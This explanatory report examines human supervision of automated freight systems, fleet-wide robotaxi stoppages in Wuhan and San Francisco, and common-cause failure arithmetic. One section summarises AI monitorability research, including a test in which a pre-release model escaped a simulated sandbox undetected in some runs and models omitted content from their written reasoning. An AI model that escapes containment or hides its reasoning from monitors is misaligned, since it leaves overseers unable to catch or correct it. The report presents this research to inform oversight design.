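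### The Teamsters and driverless trucks

The Teamsters have campaigned for laws requiring a trained person in every heavy driverless truck. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed them. The state has since begun issuing permits to test these trucks, and Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive them. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that the union is suing the state's motor vehicle department over the new rules. Kodiak's chief executive called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation."

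Driverless trucks cannot have replaced many drivers so far. If each truck runs 120 hours a week and a human driver works 60, one truck does the work of two drivers. Aurora's planned fleet of 200 would then do the work of 400 drivers, and its longer-term target of 30,000 would do the work of 60,000, about 3% of the roughly two million heavy-truck drivers in the United States. The losses would fall mainly on long motorway routes, where a truck that needs no rest saves the most time. Some displaced drivers could move to local deliveries if cheaper long-distance freight increased demand for them, but those jobs may pay less.

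### Are the safety arguments really about jobs?

Unions have an interest in finding automation unsafe, and employers in finding it safe, but that doesn't make either side's arguments wrong. Asking whether each side would change its position if the safety evidence changed is more useful than judging its arguments by its motives.

The safety evidence mostly favours automation at container terminals. Of the 32 terminals that Knatz and colleagues surveyed, 31 reported safety benefits. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, but had none in the months after it introduced automated cranes. A few months at one terminal are not conclusive, and the International Transport Forum found little robust data on overall safety. Even so, a union that objected to yard automation purely on safety grounds would have a weak case. Its argument about jobs and how the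 gains are divided is stronger and doesn't depend on safety.

Employers have removed people first from the work that was easiest to automate, which was not always the most dangerous. Lashing containers aboard ship, for example, is one of the main causes of accidents, but people still do it at automated terminals. The technical difficulty of automating it is enough to explain why.

The Teamsters' safety argument depends less on jobs, because driverless trucks share the road with the public and haven't yet driven far enough to establish their rate of fatal crashes. Keeping a person aboard would also preserve a job, so that demand alone doesn't show whether the union's motive is safety or jobs. If safety is the main concern, the union could propose a condition for removing that person, such as a set number of miles with a crash rate below that of human drivers on the same routes. If it still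 wanted someone aboard after the trucks met that condition, it would be defending the job. Companies could accept the same condition in advance and agree to put people back in the cabs if the crash rate rose.

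## What human supervisors can and cannot do

Putting a trained person in every driverless truck, as the Teamsters want, adds safety only if that person can do something useful when the truck goes wrong, and the same applies to people in control rooms. A supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, have the authority and means to act, and have enough time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a similar framework. In it, monitoring works if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention works if the overseer is able to act and a suitable action is feasible at that moment. The paper judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so a person who watches attentively but can't change anything isn't an effective overseer.

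All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The condition on time is itself a sum:

*t*ₙ + *t*ᵤ + *t*ₐ + *t*ₘ < *T*

The terms on the left are the times the supervisor needs to notice the problem, understand it and act, and the time the machine needs to respond. *T* is the time left before the harm happens.

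### A crane, a mine and a ship

| Condition | Remote crane operator | Mine controller | Ship supervisor ashore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the cranes that raise an alarm | Sees trucks on a map, but not the state of the road | Sees radar, cameras and alarms, but can't feel the ship move |
| Understand | Usually quick, from camera images | Depends on reports from people in the pit | May need minutes to grasp traffic, weather and handling |
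| Authority and means | Can stop or steer the crane | Can stop trucks, close roads and lower speed limits | Can override the system while the connection works |
| Time | Seconds | Seconds in a slide, longer if rain is forecast | Usually minutes |

Suppose a yard crane is lowering a container at one metre a second, and a lorry driver steps underneath when it is four metres overhead. An operator watching that crane who reacts within two seconds can probably stop it in time. An operator watching another crane needs an alarm, then has to find the right screen and spot the driver. Only a sensor that stops the crane by itself gives protection that doesn't depend on where the operator is looking.

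A mine controller can have even less chance to help. In the July 2017 slide on a wet ramp, the truck came to rest nine seconds after losing its grip, according to the incident summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote. The controller could have prevented the slide only by lowering the speed limit beforehand. Controllers can't see the road, so they rely on people in the pit to tell them when it is wet. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues warn that moving control rooms away from the mine makes this harder.

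Ship supervisors usually have more time to respond, but they also need more. *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch) points out that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have aboard and so depend more on the technology. They can also lose the means to act. *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025), a study for the Dutch waterways agency, identifies 11 main risks in steering inland ships from shore and treats a total loss of the data connection as critical. It concludes that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse until the ship can reliably hold a safe position or course by itself. A boatmaster asleep in a cabin would have full authority over the ship but might not reach the controls in time.

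### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why designers tend to give supervisors a job the supervisors can't do well. The paper is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators keep whatever tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the system and take over if it fails.

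Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An unpractised operator trying to move a process to a new level overshoots and corrects repeatedly, instead of moving it smoothly as a practised one would. They also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. When an operator has to take over, the process is probably already behaving abnormally, so the job takes more skill than usual.

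The operator also needs to know what is currently happening. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over at short notice has no time for this and acts on very little information.

Supervisors get less practice at manual control as automation improves. Suppose each yard crane makes 20 lifts an hour. A driver in the cab performs all 20. A supervisor of six automated cranes, who handles only the 1% of lifts that the software can't complete, performs about one an hour. If the software improves so that it fails in only 0.1% of lifts, the supervisor performs about one per eight-hour shift, and it will probably be a difficult one. For this reason, Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment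 in training operators.

The loss of manual skill may take years to appear. Bainbridge describes a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have their skills. The same could happen at sea, or at ports whose remote operators once drove cranes. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean passages and to lose skills and "ship sense" because the ships so rarely need help.

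Some of Bainbridge's remedies are easy to apply. Operators can control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too disruptive. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control. A ship's autopilot, for example, might hide a failing engine by applying more and more rudder to offset it. Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, Bainbridge recommends that the system shut down automatically. Where a failure would be too fast for people to handle and no reliable automatic response exists, Bainbridge says not to build the process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

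Training can't prepare supervisors for every fault, because nobody can simulate an unknown one. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

### How quickly people take over

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested parts of this argument in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They had 32 navigators and gamers supervise simulated vessels from shore. Participants watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one vessel or three, and had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Some had decision-support software.

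Each participant intervened twice. In the first case, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect it and take over unprompted. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time, and without the decision support. Watching for 30 minutes affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

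The longest watch was about as long as the half-hour limit, so the weak effect of watching time doesn't contradict Bainbridge. Watches of four or eight hours would be a better test. The gamers' results don't mean that ships could do without trained officers, since a short simulated emergency requires little of the seamanship officers learn over years. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, as many as there were participants, so the study can't reliably show how the factors combine. Someone watching three vessels at the end of a long night, for instance, might do much worse than the separate effects suggest.

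Far more studies have examined drivers sitting in partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly after doing something mentally demanding. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

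People in a control room probably need longer to respond than a driver in the car, because they can't look through the windscreen or feel the brakes. If they took 20 seconds, the shorter of the two time limits in the ship experiment, a ship at 12 knots would travel about 120 metres, which is often acceptable at sea. A lorry at 65 mph would travel about 580 metres, so a remote operator can't be relied on to avoid a car that suddenly pulls out.

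These times are also weak evidence of how well people take over. A person can take the controls within three seconds and still steer the wrong way. Terminals could run a version of the ship experiment with their own crane operators, recording how soon each operator acts and whether the action is right.

### How many machines can one person look after?

Mine controllers are kept busy, unlike Bainbridge's bored operator. *From truck driver to systems engineer*, by Pascoe and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 employees at a Western Australian mine that uses driverless trucks. Driving had largely disappeared, but people now built virtual models of the mine, cleared objects that the trucks had detected, and called trucks in for loading. They had also worked out their own ways of handling situations the designers hadn't planned for. Interviews at one mine can establish that this work exists,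 but not how often people get it wrong.

Supervisors can easily get into the habit of clearing detected objects without looking at them. If 99 out of 100 objects are harmless, a supervisor who does this will be right 99% of the time but will also clear the one hazard, such as a parked vehicle.

A controller quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues said that one controller looks after about 25 trucks on average, and called the work "relentless". They also cite observations in several control rooms, where controllers commonly worked up to six hours without a break and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift. Mines had trouble recruiting and keeping controllers, so those who stayed had more to do and burned out sooner. Some of the work was avoidable, because controllers had to write reports by hand on events that the fleet software could record.

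The number of supervisors a fleet needs depends on how often its machines need help and how long each request takes to handle. If 100 vehicles each send a request once every two hours, and each request takes three minutes, supervisors handle 50 requests an hour. That is 150 minutes of work, so 2.5 supervisors are busy on average.

Three operators might therefore seem enough, but requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and vary in length around the three-minute average, a standard queueing formula gives these results:

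| Operators | Share of requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 4.2 minutes |
| 4 | 32% | 38 seconds |
| 5 | 13% | 9 seconds |

Five operators would be idle half the time. This spare time keeps waits short and allows for breaks, though a manager might see it as waste.

Even five operators would be overwhelmed if all 100 vehicles needed help at once, as could happen after a shared fault like the one that stopped driverless taxis in Wuhan. At three minutes per vehicle, the operators would take an hour to help them all, and the last vehicles would wait 57 minutes for help to begin. Helping every vehicle within ten minutes would take 34 operators. Companies are unlikely to keep that many on duty for a rare event, so the vehicles have to be able to wait somewhere safe.

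This arithmetic covers only machines that signal for help. If a controller looks at each of 25 trucks in turn for ten seconds, more than four minutes pass between looks at the same truck. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers 2.8 kilometres in that time. A controller is therefore unlikely to notice a truck that goes wrong without raising an alarm.

Adding machines gradually gives operators time to adapt. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a coal mine where one person supervises up to four semi-automated bulldozers and training began with two. They also describe a 2019 collision at an Australian mine between an excavator and one of three bulldozers supervised by a trainee. Each bulldozer had four cameras, making 12 video feeds in all. The mine relied on people to follow its rule against manned machines working in a bulldozer's active lane.

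### Agents that explain themselves less

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical national infrastructure among the settings where AI agents may work. A supervisor can see a crane move, but may miss a language-model agent's mistake in a long series of small software actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI model can read it for signs of trouble.

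This kind of supervision is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the earlier models tested was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

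In another test, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what software can reach, while a monitor could see only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, but it still refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

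These tests didn't involve planning berths, and they can't show how often an agent at a port would try to evade a monitor. They matter more for whether a supervisor can understand an agent's plan. If an agent can work out a berth plan without writing down its reasoning, a planner who reads its explanation may be reading only part of the reason for the plan. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm. But a port now has more reason to check the plan itself with a separate program than to rely on the agent's explanation.

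### Three proposals for better oversight

Gaube and colleagues' most useful addition is to separate oversight by timescale. Someone can correct a single output as it happens, developers can look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and compliance staff can enforce rules and contracts. For many fast machines, only the slower review of patterns can work. At the mine with the wet ramp, nobody could have stopped the slide once it began, but someone reviewing a month of slides could have found that they happened after road watering, and then changed the speed limits.

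They also provide a template for recording what each overseer watches and which tools and powers that overseer has. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. This suggests the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but they didn't measure whether using it reduced harm.

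Herrmann discusses what a supervisor can do short of an emergency stop or a redesign. The supervisor could pause the system, take over fine control for a while, or temporarily change a threshold or rule. For example, a mine controller could lower the speed limit on one ramp for two hours after rain. The system then returns to normal by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch it back.

That automatic return is convenient in an office but can be dangerous around heavy machinery. The two mine trucks that drove off as operators were about to board them had also resumed work automatically. Herrmann requires that users can clearly see when the system has resumed, but nobody looked at the status lights on the trucks. Herrmann supports the case for temporary interventions with examples such as automatic parking and pump maintenance, not with an experiment.

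Sharma and Pursiainen match the form of oversight to the task. In steady conditions, a system would run under supervision. Restoring service after a failure would require a person's approval, because a mistake then could cause widespread harm. In an unexpected crisis, people would set the goals and limits. This is a sensible way to use people's limited attention, but it involves them when Bainbridge expects them to be least prepared. Sharma and Pursiainen recognise this and call for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises. They base their scheme on earlier research and standards and do not test it.

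Researchers could test all three proposals in a simulator by giving several groups of operators the same faults under different arrangements. They could then compare how many faults each group missed, how often it intervened needlessly and how long it took.

### When stepping in makes things worse

The strongest argument against human oversight is that a person who interferes with a reliable system may cause more errors than they prevent. Suppose the system makes a wrong decision with probability *p*. The supervisor corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if:

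*pc* > (1 − *p*)*s*

Supervision that improves a mediocre system can make an excellent one worse. If the system is wrong once in 20 decisions and the supervisor catches half of its errors, supervision helps as long as the supervisor spoils fewer than about one good decision in 38. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the limit drops to about one in 2,000, and few people are that careful.

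Mines provide several examples. In June 2014, a worker who was calibrating a driverless truck from its cab accidentally switched it to manual mode. Fifteen seconds later, the truck mounted an earth bank, according to the summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote. In the 2018 collision, a worker who had come to recover a stopped truck had just restarted it by hand when it and a driverless truck collided. When the automatic assignment failed, controllers had to order some trucks remotely to tip their loads, and trucks sometimes tipped on a red light because the controller hadn't checked the signal.

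People have also prevented accidents that the automation would have caused. In May 2018, an autonomous drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where a manned drill was working. Workers nearby saw it and called the control room, which stopped the rig about 15 metres from the other drill. Someone had entered the wrong boundary in the software, so the rig's own checks would have been little help. The workers had no direct way to stop the rig, and the control room operator hadn't noticed the danger. Together they met all four conditions, but only because the rig moved slowly enough to allow time for a phone or radio call.

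The inequality also wrongly treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error does 100 times as much damage as a needless intervention, the supervisor of the system that errs once in 1,000 decisions can spoil up to about 5% of good decisions and still do more good than harm. That ratio of damage is often realistic when the intervention is a brief stop in a fenced yard, but not when it involves taking manual control of a moving truck or overriding a sensor, because a mistaken intervention can itself cause a collision.

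Operators could make some interventions much easier than others. Anyone on site should be able to stop a machine where stopping is safe, and a controller should be able to lower a speed limit without asking permission. Overriding an obstacle warning could require a second person to check the camera image first. This would have added little delay at the mine where trucks reversed over unmapped earth banks, because the trucks had already stopped to wait for a decision.

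## When a whole fleet stops at once

Those trucks could wait for a decision because they had stopped on a private road, with no public traffic behind them. Stopping was their fallback state, the condition a system enters when it cannot continue normally. Designers choose this state in advance, and the machine must be able to reach it using whatever still works after the fault.

If a yard crane loses power, its brakes clamp and the container hangs where it is. Engineers call a system that stops safely like this fail-safe. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, as an aircraft does until it lands. Many freight machines fall between the two, so it helps to ask how long each one must keep working before it can stop without endangering anyone.

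### Where stopping is safe

"When in doubt, stop" is a sound rule for an AGV in a fenced terminal because the vehicle can stop immediately, though doing so delays the vehicles behind it.

Stopping on the spot is a poor rule for a lorry in a motorway lane, where traffic at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second. If the nearest safe place is an exit a mile ahead, the lorry needs two minutes to get there at 30 mph. Its steering, its brakes and some of its sensors have to keep working for those two minutes, so it may need to carry spares of each.

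A ship in a narrow channel may need much longer, since three nautical miles at 8 knots take more than 22 minutes. Stopping the engine makes matters worse because a rudder needs water flowing past it to steer. The wind or current can then push the ship onto the bank. Dropping anchor might save the ship but block the channel.

A port as a whole can't just stop, because ships already at sea keep arriving. At Shanghai, each hour of stoppage would add nearly 6,000 TEU to the backlog. A port's fallback has to be a slower way of working, such as putting drivers back in the vehicles that still have cabs.

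The usual term for a road vehicle's fallback state, "minimal-risk condition", therefore overstates how safe that state is. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A proposed amendment to the draft rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". That wording is more accurate because a stop may reduce the danger without minimising it.

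A fallback state can also be safe for one vehicle and harmful for the road network. A car that stops in a city street delays the drivers behind it, but if a hundred stop on the main roads, they also delay ambulances, police and the crews coming to move the cars. Developers will not see this effect if they test one vehicle at a time.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu began to stop in traffic in Wuhan, the largest market for its Apollo Go service. The police started receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). Cars stood on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that, according to a traffic police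 officer, at least 100 cars were affected.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Calls from the car to customer service failed, and about half an hour later an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the hard shoulder. Lu left at about 11 p.m., when the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reports. The police recorded no injuries, though Wang mentions videos of rear-end collisions.

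It is unclear how much of the fleet stopped. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000 cars as of late 2024, while the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline puts it at about 400. A hundred stopped cars would be a tenth of the first figure and a quarter of the second, and some of the others may have been parked at the time.

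The only official finding on the cause is a preliminary one from the police, who blamed a "system failure". This implies a shared fault rather than a hundred separate breakdowns, but little else. The press offered a more specific explanation, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were as a precaution. A commentary carried by 凤凰网科技 presents this as fact without naming a source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. The analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought a flaw in the algorithms was also possible.

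Lu's experience gives the communication theory some support. If a car can stand still for two hours and then drive itself to the shoulder, its steering, brakes and sensors are probably sound, and it was more likely missing a connection or an instruction. But a software fault in the servers, repaired by Baidu during the evening, could have had the same effect.

A city transport official promised on 2 April to publish the findings. By early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to the Chinese trade site FintecDaily. In November the company credited Apollo Go with an "excellent" safety record. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), which reports Baidu's third-quarter results, doesn't explain the Wuhan outage. Without an explanation, other operators can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

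The outage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. In April three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis, and China stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities, though Baidu's competitor Pony AI said its existing services were operating normally. Some cities gradually began issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). The freeze had held up expansion by Baidu's competitors for around three months. By early August, Apollo Go was again carrying passengers in three outlying districts of Wuhan, its largest market, which had been closed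 for about four months after the one-evening stoppage.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months before the Wuhan outage, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 driverless cars in the Bay Area. Many of them stopped at junctions.

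Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

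On this account, the fleet could stop without any fault in the cars or the servers. The cars all faced dark traffic signals, and their requests for help overloaded the limited number of people available to answer them, as one would expect from the queueing figures for remote supervisors.

Waymo's figure counts only successful crossings. Fast Company later reviewed city documents, and the Ukrainian site GSMinfo summarises its findings. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, for a total of at least 53 hours, and people had to remove about 60 cars by hand. Some of those stops may have been in ordinary traffic jams, since much of the city was gridlocked. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on those calls. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F.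 power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. to say a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m.

The cars also blocked one another. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car independently. This resembles a deadlock among AGVs, except that a terminal's control system tracks every AGV's position and can order any of them to move.

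Waymo then updated the whole fleet to give its cars information about regional power cuts and make them cross dark junctions more decisively. The update addressed only power cuts. On the Fourth of July 2026, Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again, this time in holiday traffic, and Lurie asked California for statewide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November after cars stalled on flooded streets.

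A regulator or operator can also take a whole fleet off the road because its vehicles share a weakness. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Three of the incidents happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo had tightened its operating limits to keep cars away from freeway closures. The company recalled about 4,500 cars, after recalling about 3,900 in June for similar behaviour, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo could keep serving city streets, but a freight company facing the same ban would have to stop most of its service, because its trucks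 drive mostly on highways.

### How far taxis are evidence about freight

Waymo has more than 4,000 cars, while Aurora had about 50 driverless trucks in late October 2026, so rare events that involve many vehicles appear first in taxi fleets. In both kinds of fleet, many vehicles run the same software and rely on the same remote staff for help. The stalls in Wuhan and San Francisco are good evidence that the vehicles in such a fleet can all stop together. Automated terminals and mines depend even more on central control, and mine trucks are designed to stop when they lose contact with the network.

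How often whole taxi fleets stop can't be used to predict how often truck fleets will, because the software and the roads differ and there have been only a few large stoppages. The harm differs too. A stopped truck has no passengers to trap, and a company that runs ten fixed routes can survey safe stopping places along all of them in advance, which a taxi company can't easily do for every city street. But highway traffic is faster, and moving a loaded truck takes a qualified driver or a heavy recovery vehicle. The location of the stopped trucks matters as much as their number. Twenty trucks spread evenly over 1,000 miles of highway would be about 50 miles apart, while the same twenty on a port's only access road could close the port to all trucks.

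### Why independent faults are the wrong model

A common-cause failure occurs when many units fail at once because they share a component, network, software version or condition. Even if only a small share of failures have a common cause, they can account for most of the risk to a fleet.

Suppose each of 100 trucks stops unexpectedly once per 1,000 hours, and 5% of those stops have a cause that the whole fleet shares. If λ is the rate at which one truck stops and β is the shared fraction, the rate of fleet-wide stops is:

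βλ = 0.05 × (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 20,000 per hour

The whole fleet stops at once about every 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years of continuous operation. The number of trucks doesn't affect this interval because one event stops them all. In 20,000 hours the trucks make 2,000 unexpected stops in total, and one fleet-wide stop accounts for 100 of those, or 5%.

If every cause were independent, a whole fleet would practically never stop at once. Suppose each stop lasts half an hour, so that each truck is stopped 0.05% of the time. The chance that all 100 are stopped at a given moment would be 0.0005¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³³⁰. Even any five of them would be stopped together only about once in 5,000 years.

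Making individual trucks more reliable does not make fleet-wide stops less frequent. If engineers removed 90% of the independent faults, a truck would stop once every 6,900 hours instead of every 1,000. The company could truthfully report a sevenfold improvement, but the whole fleet would still stop at once every 2.3 years, and shared causes would account for about a third of each truck's stops.

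The 5% is an assumption, and a real fleet's figure is hard to measure for the same reason as its rate of fatal crashes. An operator would need almost seven years without a shared stop to be 95% confident that such stops are rarer than the model assumes. The model also assumes that a shared fault stops every truck, whereas the Wuhan fault may have stopped only a tenth of the fleet. Operators can learn more by causing faults deliberately, for example by disconnecting a server during a test and recording how many vehicles stop and where.

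### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to install new software on a few trucks first. If an update contains a fault that stops a truck once per 1,000 hours, running five trucks from a fleet of 100 continuously for 25 days has a 95% chance of revealing it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike skipped this step, sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staging also delays an urgent safety fix by 25 days for the other 95 trucks, unless the operator makes an exception. And it can't reveal a fault that appears only at full scale. Waymo's confirmation checks, for example, worked well until hundreds of cars needed them on the same afternoon.

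Local fallback means that a vehicle can use its own sensors and stored maps to find a safe place to stop, without the cloud or a remote worker. Zhu argues that the Wuhan cars should have pulled over instead of stopping in live lanes. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving covers goods vehicles, takes effect on 1 July 2027, and sets requirements for when and how a vehicle carries out a minimum-risk strategy. 凤凰网科技 reports that a June draft required vehicles to cope by themselves when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

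This remedy has the best evidence from real fleets, though the evidence is indirect. Waymo's cars used a rule stored on board to make 7,000 crossings at junctions where the traffic lights were out, and Waymo says the delays came from cars that requested confirmation. But it doesn't say how many crossings needed no confirmation, so they can't all be counted as cases where the car managed on its own.

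Moving a vehicle after a fault can also be worse than leaving it where it is. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian along the road as it tried to pull over. A truck therefore needs to check what is around and beneath it before it heads for the shoulder, and stay where it is if it can't check. That requires extra sensors and duplicate steering and brakes, which raise the price of every truck.

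A second mobile network protects against the loss of the first. If each network is down 0.1% of the time, a truck with one connection is cut off for almost nine hours a year, while a truck with two fully independent connections is cut off for about 32 seconds. If 5% of each network's downtime comes from something they share, such as a cable or a power supply, the second figure rises to about 26 minutes. The second network still helps a great deal, but only if the operator has checked what the two have in common. It requires another modem and subscription per truck, and it doesn't help if the fleet's own servers fail. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the US government to require backup remote operations for such failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

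Buying from two suppliers limits how much of the fleet can be stopped by one software fault or by one attacker who breaks into a supplier's system. If each supplier's trucks all stop at once every 20,000 hours, one half of the fleet or the other will stop about every 14 months, but both halves will almost never stop together. The operator has to pay for two maintenance systems and two kinds of training. Pony AI's cars kept running after the Wuhan outage, as one would expect, but the company only named other cities where they did, so this is weak evidence that mixing suppliers would have kept Wuhan's traffic moving. Having two suppliers also offers little protection from floods or dark traffic lights, which affect both suppliers' trucks.

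A limit on fleet size keeps a shared stop small enough to clear, but does not prevent one. Cummings estimates that a robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo. At that rate, ten recovery crews could clear 30 vehicles in an hour but would need 3 hours and 20 minutes for 100. Loaded trucks would probably take longer. The limit should therefore apply to a particular road or district and depend on the number of crews available nearby. San Francisco already keeps robotaxis out of the area around large events, which is a temporary limit of zero. Companies would lose business on all the days when nothing goes wrong, and a company that needs a large fleet to become profitable will resist the limit.

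Nobody has published a trial of these remedies on a whole driverless fleet. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail that, after the San Francisco blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than either outage because it could cut the power and both mobile networks, block the places where vehicles would pull over, and keep recovery crews busy elsewhere.

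## Cyberattacks and dependence on suppliers

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can pick the one component that a whole port relies on and disable it on a busy day. At a container terminal, that component is usually the terminal operating system. Without its records, cranes and lorries are not assigned jobs, whether software or people drive them.

### How an attack on an office can stop a crane

A terminal's office systems, which handle email, invoices and bookings, have to exchange data with its planning software and operational technology. The planning software needs container lists from shipping lines, and the office can't send a bill without reports from the machines. Firewalls limit what can pass between the systems, but blocking all data would leave the terminal unable to assign work to its cranes.

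Malware that enters through an office email can stop a crane without infecting it. If the malware encrypts the container list, a working crane has no instructions for its next move. Even if the list is intact, the operator may disconnect the terminal as a precaution because nobody yet knows how far the intruder has got.

*Maritime Port Digitization and Systemic Cyber Risk*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a hypothetical attack that starts outside the port. Malware infects a shipping management company, spreads through routine exchanges between programs, and disrupts port, terminal and customs systems. The scenario, which comes from a 2019 risk analysis, shows how an attack could spread but not how likely one is.

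### Maersk, Nagoya and DP World Australia

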